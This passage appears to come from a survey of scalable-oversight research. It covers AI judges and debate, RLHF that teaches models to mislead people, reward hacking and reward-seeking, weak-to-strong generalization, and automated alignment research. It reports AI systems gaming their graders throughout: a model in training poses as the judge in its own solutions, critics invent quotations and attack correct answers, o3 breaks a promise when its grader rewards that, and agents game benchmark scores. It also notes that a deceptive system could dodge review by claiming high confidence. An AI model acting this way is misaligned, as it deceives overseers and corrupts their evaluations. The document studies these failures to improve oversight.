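Shi and colleagues measured how much two judges' mistakes overlapped using a correlation, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the judges always go wrong on the same items. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between people and a model. On items set aside for testing, always picking the judge who was right would give 74.9 percent accuracy for the two models and 78 to 79 percent for people paired with either model. So although people were slightly less accurate than Sonnet, they complemented a model better than a second model did.

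Panels of AI judges have the same problem. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of other models' answers. The best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time, and the best of all possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61 percent of the time. The judges were given the correct answers, so their task was much easier than judging work beyond human ability.

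Laddha and colleagues explain the tiny gain with a formula for the random error in a panel's vote. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between their mistakes, the variance of the error is proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

*K* judges with correlation ρ reduce the error only as much as *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent judges would. If the judges are independent, ρ is 0 and the bracket equals 1, so each extra judge counts in full. The table applies this formula to the two correlations that Shi and colleagues measured.

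| Correlation between mistakes | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | Any number of judges is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.41 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.60, a thousand judges are worth less than two independent ones.

### Keeping human judgment independent

Help that gave people an answer weakened their judgment in all three complementarity studies, although the evidence from Xu and colleagues is weaker. When they showed people the AI's two most likely answers, accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues offered several answers, shuffled them and hid the AI's confidence, but this didn't solve the problem. Showing people quotations without a verdict worked better, but only one study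 tested this, and only on facts that people could look up.

People could also form an opinion before they see the AI's. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this, because earlier research on decision-making found that this can reduce over-reliance. One of Bowman and colleagues' participants had used a similar approach, asking the model for facts and definitions before asking about the question as a whole, and said this made it easier to avoid being primed to believe false answers.

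The surest way to keep human judgments independent is to collect them without any AI help and combine them with the AI's afterward, as in the first fact-checking result. But if people see only the items the AI is unsure about, they never review its confident mistakes. In the DeepMind study, the reported accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes. People reviewed 280 sentences, which included only about 111 of those mistakes, so the other 125 went unchecked. A system trying to deceive its overseers could avoid review by reporting high confidence.

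## Training runs that reward a model for convincing a judge

Most of the experiments described so far tested judges without training a model to convince them. Training is a harder test because reinforcement learning makes whatever the judge rewards more common, including wrong answers that the judge accepts. A weakness in the judge that hardly matters at first can therefore end up determining what the model learns.

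Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to hard questions. At first, 49 percent are right, and the judge accepts 80 percent of those. Another 50 percent are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts 10 percent of them. The last 1 percent are wrong but contain a trick, such as confidently citing a theorem that doesn't exist, and the judge accepts 90 percent of them. Each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

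| Rounds of training | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right | Wrong answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 49% | 12% |
| 2 | 79% | 96% | 59% |
| 10 | 81% | 94% | 90% |
| 30 | 84% | 59% | 90% |
| 50 | 89% | 12% | 90% |

In a test before training, the judge would have accepted only 12 percent of wrong answers. Training helps at first because the model stops giving plainly wrong answers, but then more and more of its answers use the trick. A developer without an answer key sees only the first column of percentages, which rises throughout. The numbers are invented, but real training runs have shown the same pattern.

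### When the score rises and the quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against one of these trained reward models and tracked the gold model's score.

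They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the learned reward model scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would originally have written, α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β determines how soon over-optimization sets in. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after testing values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for values up to 60,000.

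Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but more comparisons help very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the amount of optimization (the square of *d*), then the achievable gain grows roughly as

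$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million would raise the ceiling by only about 41 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and it fit the results closely.

Both studies defined the gold model's judgments as correct, so errors could come only from copying those judgments imperfectly. Neither study covers errors that arise when people misjudge the outputs.

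### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes people misjudge outputs more often. They trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long stories and articles and to write programs. They did not tell the models to deceive anyone. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its task. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

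They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
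|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Each question in the first row had only two possible answers, and people ended up doing worse than random guessing.

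Training made the models' wrong answers harder to catch. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on running tests. One faulty program from a trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The original model's attempt at the same task passed 58 percent of the full set, yet its faults were easier to catch.

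People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so their judgments didn't get worse for lack of effort. The flawed reward caused the decline. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

The models were small, and the evaluators had only three minutes to read a long text. With an afternoon, they would surely have caught more. But even unlimited time may not be enough to check work beyond human ability, so these evaluators are a reasonable stand-in for people judging such work. A developer who spot-checks a few answers is in the same position as these evaluators.

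A more careful judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with judges that reason before they decide. Models trained under the reasoning judges scored well with a separate gold-standard judge by learning to write adversarial outputs. Those outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark that relies on an AI judge.

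### Training models to win debates

Debate is supposed to help by rewarding a second model for exposing such tricks. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates against copies of itself. It debated stories that the judge couldn't read, and software marked which quotations from them were genuine. The judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing with whoever was speaking.

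Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' reward depended only on winning. The researchers also trained consultants, who face no opponent. The consultants became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

During training, debaters also nearly doubled the amount they quoted from the story, while consultants came to quote less and repeat themselves more. The debaters who did best with the training judge also did best with a different judge, GPT-4o, but the consultants' success carried over much less well. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of the training judge.

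Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, however. Arnesen and colleagues gave the judge the same kind of one-sided speeches in several arrangements.

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from seeing a case for each answer. Single-round debates, with no chance to reply, were as good as two-round debates. That is a problem for the theory that debate works because an opponent finds the flaw.

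### Training against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, describes a training experiment without assigned answers or hidden texts. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

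In the baseline, a player called Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, a player called Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides. One model plays both parts and learns from both. The judge votes eight times on each solution, and if *r* is the share of votes that go to Alice, then

$$\text{Alice's reward} = r, \qquad \text{Bob's reward} = 1 - r$$

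If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Bob gains only by lowering *r*, so his reward is higher if he attacks every solution, including the correct ones. The standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but the reward had a stronger effect. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely by the end.

The team used the answer key only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for matching it.

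| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the first and last rows that debate closed:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The 45 percent figure is rough because the whole gap is under five points and only one run used the answer key. If that run's true peak was 75.9 percent, the bottom of its margin of error, debate closed about two-thirds of the gap.

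The difference after the peak matters more than these two points. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. She did this in about 90 percent of her solutions when training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, Alice's accuracy leveled off near its peak.

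The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who does no better than chance. If the judge accepts *a* right answers and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* wrong answers and *d* right ones, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ab - cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}$$

For the invented judge who passed 10 percent of wrong outputs before training and 60 percent afterward, the coefficient falls from 0.77 to 0.30. In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

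This stability matters because the team used the answer key to find the 72.6 percent peak. A developer without one would see the reward still rising and train the model well past its peak. With debate, the developer could stop at almost any point after the plateau began and lose little.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer. The judge tended to believe longer critiques, so Bob won on almost every problem. In a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team wrote that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. When the judge rejects nearly every answer, Alice is not rewarded more for right answers than for wrong ones.

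Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. But a limit also stops Bob from fully explaining a subtle error, and the hardest errors probably need the longest explanations.

Even with the limit, Bob differed from the critic that the theory describes. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, wrote in capitals and announced catastrophic flaws. The team considers some of this acceptable because developers would keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. A dishonest critic can still do harm if the judge believes false objections and Alice learns to avoid sound methods that draw them.

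A separate team ran a similar experiment at about the same time and saw more of the harm. The model in Alice's role became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In the longer debates, the critic sometimes first agreed with a solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

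Training a model to convince a judge can make it more accurate even if the judge often makes mistakes. If the judge accepts 40 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, a right answer still earns eight times as much reward on average as a wrong one. If the two rates become equal, the reward no longer favors right answers.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different results mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems and recognize right solutions, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it could still improve. In the DeepMind experiment, both players still had a lot of mathematics to learn, so they could win by getting better at it instead of by manipulating the judge. But DeepMind's critics also exploited the judge when they had no word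 limit, so that limit may explain the different results as much as the harder problems do.

Several further tests at DeepMind bear on how far the method can go:

- **A weaker judge.** The team stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice's accuracy now held up best when she could answer Bob's critique, and this extra turn nearly made up for the weaker judge. Bob, however, invented quotations from her solution.
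- **Comparing two solutions.** When the judge picked the better of two solutions, as raters do in standard RLHF, the model learned to exploit it faster than in the baseline.
- **Players told to mislead.** Alice recovered almost completely from an instruction to give wrong answers, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.
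- **A critic rewarded for the truth.** With the answer key, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When his reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly.

The last result is the most worrying for human oversight, because a critic may recognize a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate helped only judges who checked what the critic said.

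Other debate protocols have had less success in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents on prover-estimator debate, in which one side gives odds. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the outcome as incentive misalignment.

### Training the checker as well

DeepMind's judge stayed fixed while the players learned its weaknesses. Another approach is to retrain the judge on the answers that fool it. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They rewarded a helpful prover for correct solutions that a small verifier accepted, and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that fooled it. They then trained the verifier on solutions from both provers.

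As training went on, people with little time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Training the helpful prover to be readable also left it less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. Training the verifier required solutions already labeled right or wrong, so the method doesn't by itself extend to problems that nobody can grade.

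In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model to write full proofs, which an answer key can't grade. They trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and predict the grade mathematicians had given it (0, 0.5 or 1). At first the verifier could earn full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right grade and inventing the flaws. So they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a report full of invented flaws earned little.

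The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its grades. But the meta-verifier assigned those scores, so the increase partly measures how well the verifier learned to write reports that the meta-verifier scores highly.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade them. If *s* is the verifier's grade, *s*′ is the model's own grade and *m* is the score for its explanation, then its reward was

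$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the model accurately explains what is wrong with it, and 0 if the model calls it complete. The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, as long as the verifier can tell a worthless proof from a complete one.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier examine each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it reported. In the last two rounds of training, labels produced this way replaced human labels entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition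 in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded those proofs.

The result is good evidence that people can start a chain of checkers and then let it run without them. This is partly because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, as Christiano argued in the exchange with Wentworth. But the mathematicians could grade the sample proofs and the early reports, and could look at the final proofs to see whether the chain had stayed accurate. Nobody has shown that such a chain stays accurate several steps past the point where people can check it.

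### Models that learn to please the grader

Besides teaching a model particular tricks, training may teach it to work out what its grader wants and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking but not necessarily reward-seeking. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly whenever it thinks good behavior will earn a high score.

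*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Such cases are suggestive, but a model that suspects it is being tested may hide how it normally behaves. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders want honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. If each copy does what its grader rewards, then beliefs about the grader are affecting the model's behavior.

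They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
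| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the main change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The model could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a high score.

A second honesty test gave similar results, as did tests of programming style in which the grader and another authority preferred different ways of writing the same code. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, company leaders and an invented European law. Its behavior changed much less when two of those other authorities conflicted with each other.

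Højmark and colleagues checked the method on an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one.

The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one model, and the increase was weak or uncertain on some tests. Training on false documents may also change a model in unintended ways. Still, the finding identifies a problem that more accurate ratings wouldn't solve. If a judge always rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeker give the same answers and earn the same ratings. They may answer differently only when they believe that nobody is grading them, or that the grader wants something else.

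### Whether mathematics is a fair test

The DeepMind team chose mathematics because an answer key could show when the judge was being fooled. This choice may make debate look more effective than it would be on other tasks. In mathematics, a critic can often point to one faulty line that the judge can recalculate, but an objection to a research plan may come down to opinion. The judge could also solve about two-thirds of the problems unaided. And the answer key let the team see that accuracy collapsed when critiques had no word limit, and then fix the rules. Developers working on a task without an answer key might not notice that the rules needed fixing.

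In other ways, the mathematics results may understate what debate can do. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and it could be right even if her reasoning was flawed. A judge who accepted Bob's objection might therefore still have had to solve the problem from scratch. If the task had been to judge the reasoning, one confirmed error would have been enough to reject it. Debate also had little room to improve on training with the judge alone, since training on the answer key did less than five points better.

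The obvious next step is to try debate on tasks with no definite answers, such as open-ended research. The team suggests measuring success with a more powerful AI judge that isn't used in training. But the models trained under reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that also impressed other AI judges, so a high score from a stronger judge might only mean that the same tricks fooled it.

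## Learning from weak or partial labels

Debate, critics and task splitting are all meant to make people's verdicts more accurate. Developers could instead train a model on the labels people can already give and rely on it to generalize correctly. Those labels may contain mistakes, cover only the easier problems, or rule out one answer without showing which one is right.

Learning from weak or partial labels can work if the model already has most of the knowledge it needs. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned what makes code do what the user asked. It then only has to learn from the labels which property people care about.

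As in RLHF, shared mistakes in the labels do more harm than random ones. If people approve every faulty program that has neat comments, the model can learn to do the same.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They worked in three steps:

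1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling on what the student could achieve.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, the measure by which debate training closed about 45 percent of its gap:

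$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the small supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the student has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, for a PGR of 0.5. A student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. The student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

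| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% with the weakest supervisor and strongest student | Rewarding confidence in the student's own answers (nearly 80%) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close | Using models of intermediate size, each labeling examples for the next |
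| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without their labels (roughly 10 to 20 points more) |

The last row is the most relevant to human feedback because the reward model in RLHF predicts preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

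The confidence method rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they disagree with the label. This made students copy fewer mistakes from the labels. But it didn't help on every set of questions, and with smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

When the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse within the first pass through the training data, because they were learning their supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Developers who train a model to convince a judge face the same problem.

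A developer without an answer key can measure how often the student disagrees with its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. To rely on this result, a developer would have to know that the assumptions hold. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that agreement between teacher and student isn't enough to determine how much a particular student would gain from a particular teacher.

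Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. The more serious is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human writing. A model trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answers a person would give, including the wrong ones. The student models in the experiment had not already learned to imitate small models in this way, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. That trend could reverse when the supervisor is a person.

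The other reason is that the students had probably seen human answers to similar questions in their training text. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out.

### Training on problems people can judge

People can avoid giving wrong labels by labeling only the problems they understand. Easy-to-hard generalization means that a model trained on those problems also does well on harder ones.

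*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared models that had seen easy examples, hard examples or none. On hard questions, easy examples usually gave 70 to 100 percent of the improvement that hard examples gave. In one test, a model that had seen ten solved problems at about third-grade level did almost as well on college questions as one that had seen ten college problems. Third-grade problems contain no college science, so the model must have learned from them what kind of answer to give and used knowledge it already had.

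Training on easy examples can work better than training on hard ones if people often mislabel the hard ones. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people who have or are pursuing doctorates can make mistakes on as many as 40 percent of some specialized physics problems.

A grader may generalize further than a model that produces answers. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to grade solutions to competition mathematics problems, step by step in some cases. The problems had five levels of difficulty, and training used only levels 1 to 3. The reward models then scored attempts at problems from all five levels.

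A 34-billion-parameter model trained on the easy problems got 46 percent right by majority vote among 256 attempts. Accuracy rose to 52.5 percent when a grader trained on easy problems scored 1,024 attempts. Neither figure measures accuracy on hard problems alone, because the test also included easy ones, but the graders helped especially on levels 4 and 5, the hardest. In some cases, reinforcement learning with such a grader beat training on correct answers from all five levels. The graders may have still worked on hard problems because the solutions consist largely of steps that also occur in easy ones.

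Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less generalization. They rated each question's difficulty by how well thousands of language models had answered it, then sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty. They trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others. On a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest group did well on the groups closest to it in difficulty but quickly got worse on the harder half. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, training sometimes made the model less accurate.

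The two teams also meant different things by "hard". Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, such as grade level. Kordi and colleagues found that these measures hardly matched what models found difficult. For human feedback, the human measure is better because what matters is whether people can supply the labels. But a problem that no person can solve may well be hard for models too. Kordi and colleagues also trained models to answer questions rather than grade solutions, so their results don't directly contradict those of Sun and colleagues.

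Some researchers have tried using no outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, which did better than weak human labels at guessing a blogger's gender, a task on which models far outperform people. To show the method's limits, the researchers invented a reader who likes poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than chance at picking the preferred poem. Nothing a model has learned about good poems favors mentioning the sun, so someone would still have to tell it about that preference.

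Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that tests of all these methods may have been too easy. In many test sets, truth is the most noticeable difference between the statements, true and false ones are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Real data may have none of these properties. For example, a model might sort political claims by which party would make them rather than by whether they are true. Canavan and colleagues built test sets that lacked each property and found that no method reliably did well on any of them. Combining methods helped only partly.

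### Labels that only rule an answer out

For some problems, no single expert knows enough to pick the right answer, but many can reject a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) showed how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

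Each question has a fixed list of options, with one specialist responsible for each option. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct. The question gets an ordinary label if the specialist says yes, and otherwise a complementary label, which marks that option as wrong.

Suppose the specialist has said no in 1,000 cases, each with four possible diagnoses (heart, lung, kidney or nerve disease). The AI system's diagnosis is right in 700 of them, but nobody knows that.

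| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist ruled out the AI's answer | 0 | 100 |
| The specialist ruled out a different answer | 700 | 200 |

When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of three wrong options, and the random choice of specialist makes each of them equally likely to be the one ruled out. The specialists therefore catch about a third of the mistakes. They caught 100, so there were probably about 300 in total, and the AI is right about 70 percent of the time. In general, if there are *K* options and the AI avoids the ruled-out option in a share *q* of cases, then

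$$\text{estimated accuracy} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

Here *q* is 0.9, and 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Each of these labels carries less information than an ordinary one, so the estimate needs more of them. If *A* is the AI's accuracy, matching the precision of one ordinary label takes

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

complementary labels. That is about 3.9 in the example. With 16 options and an AI that is right only 20 percent of the time, it is 71.

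Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers. On medical exam questions, it estimated the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano at 90.6 percent, compared with 92.7 percent using the full answer key. Adding a few ordinary labels made the estimates steadier. The researchers also used complementary labels to guide an automated search for better ways of organizing AI agents, and the resulting designs outperformed those made by hand.

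The researchers generated the labels from the answer keys rather than asking specialists. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies them. If 2 percent of the "no" labels wrongly rule out the right answer, a perfect AI would appear 94 percent accurate with four options and only 70 percent accurate with 16. Yin and colleagues suggest asking engineers whether a bug comes from their part of a product, but engineers may be too quick to rule out their own work.

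The method also estimates only average accuracy. In the table, an answer that the specialist didn't rule out still has a 22 percent chance of being wrong. The method also needs a list of options that includes the right one, which is hard to write for a research plan.

### AI agents that study weak supervision

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better weak-to-strong methods. The student model had 4 billion parameters and its teacher had half a billion. The student's main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

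Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, which scored 0.78, treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence. Suppose the untrained student gives answer A an 80 percent chance of being better, while a teacher who is right 60 percent of the time on such pairs picks B. The chance that A is better is then

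$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

so the student trains on a label that still favors A. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example, then repeats the calculation as the student improves.

The agents' methods worked less consistently elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the best method a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the researchers tried the method based on unreliable labels on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it improved results by half a point, which could easily be chance. Sonnet's untrained preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and the researchers suspect they measured those preferences badly.

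The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the student to pick it.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests instead of learning from the teacher.
- Some trained the same model repeatedly with different random settings and kept the luckiest result.
- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

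The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but agents found new tricks after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

The student learned from weak labels, but the agents chose even the honest methods using scores from an answer key, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. The 0.97 therefore shows how well weak labels can work when someone with the right answers picks the training method. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, though the researchers could still adjust settings for those tasks.

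### The circularity of automated alignment research

If AI systems invent the methods for supervising AI, mistakes in their research could weaken the supervision of every later system. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could happen even if no system tries to sabotage the work. Alignment research includes judgments that people often get wrong, such as how much an honesty test reveals about behavior in real use. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

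Those mistakes may also be related. If ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and those chances are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times. But if the studies share an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is, the chance that they all miss the flaw is at least 5 percent. The team, which includes Irving, one of debate's inventors, says that debate and the other existing protocols have no good way to combine related evidence like this.

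People usually reply that some of this research can be scored. Anthropic's agents, for example, had their methods scored against an answer key, so they didn't have to persuade anyone that the methods worked. Anthropic hopes that methods found this way will help train agents to judge research that has no clear score.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up study published in August by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, supports part of this reply. In the study, Claude found fixes for ten types of alignment failure. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the cheats became a reported result. In most of these cases, agents reran the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

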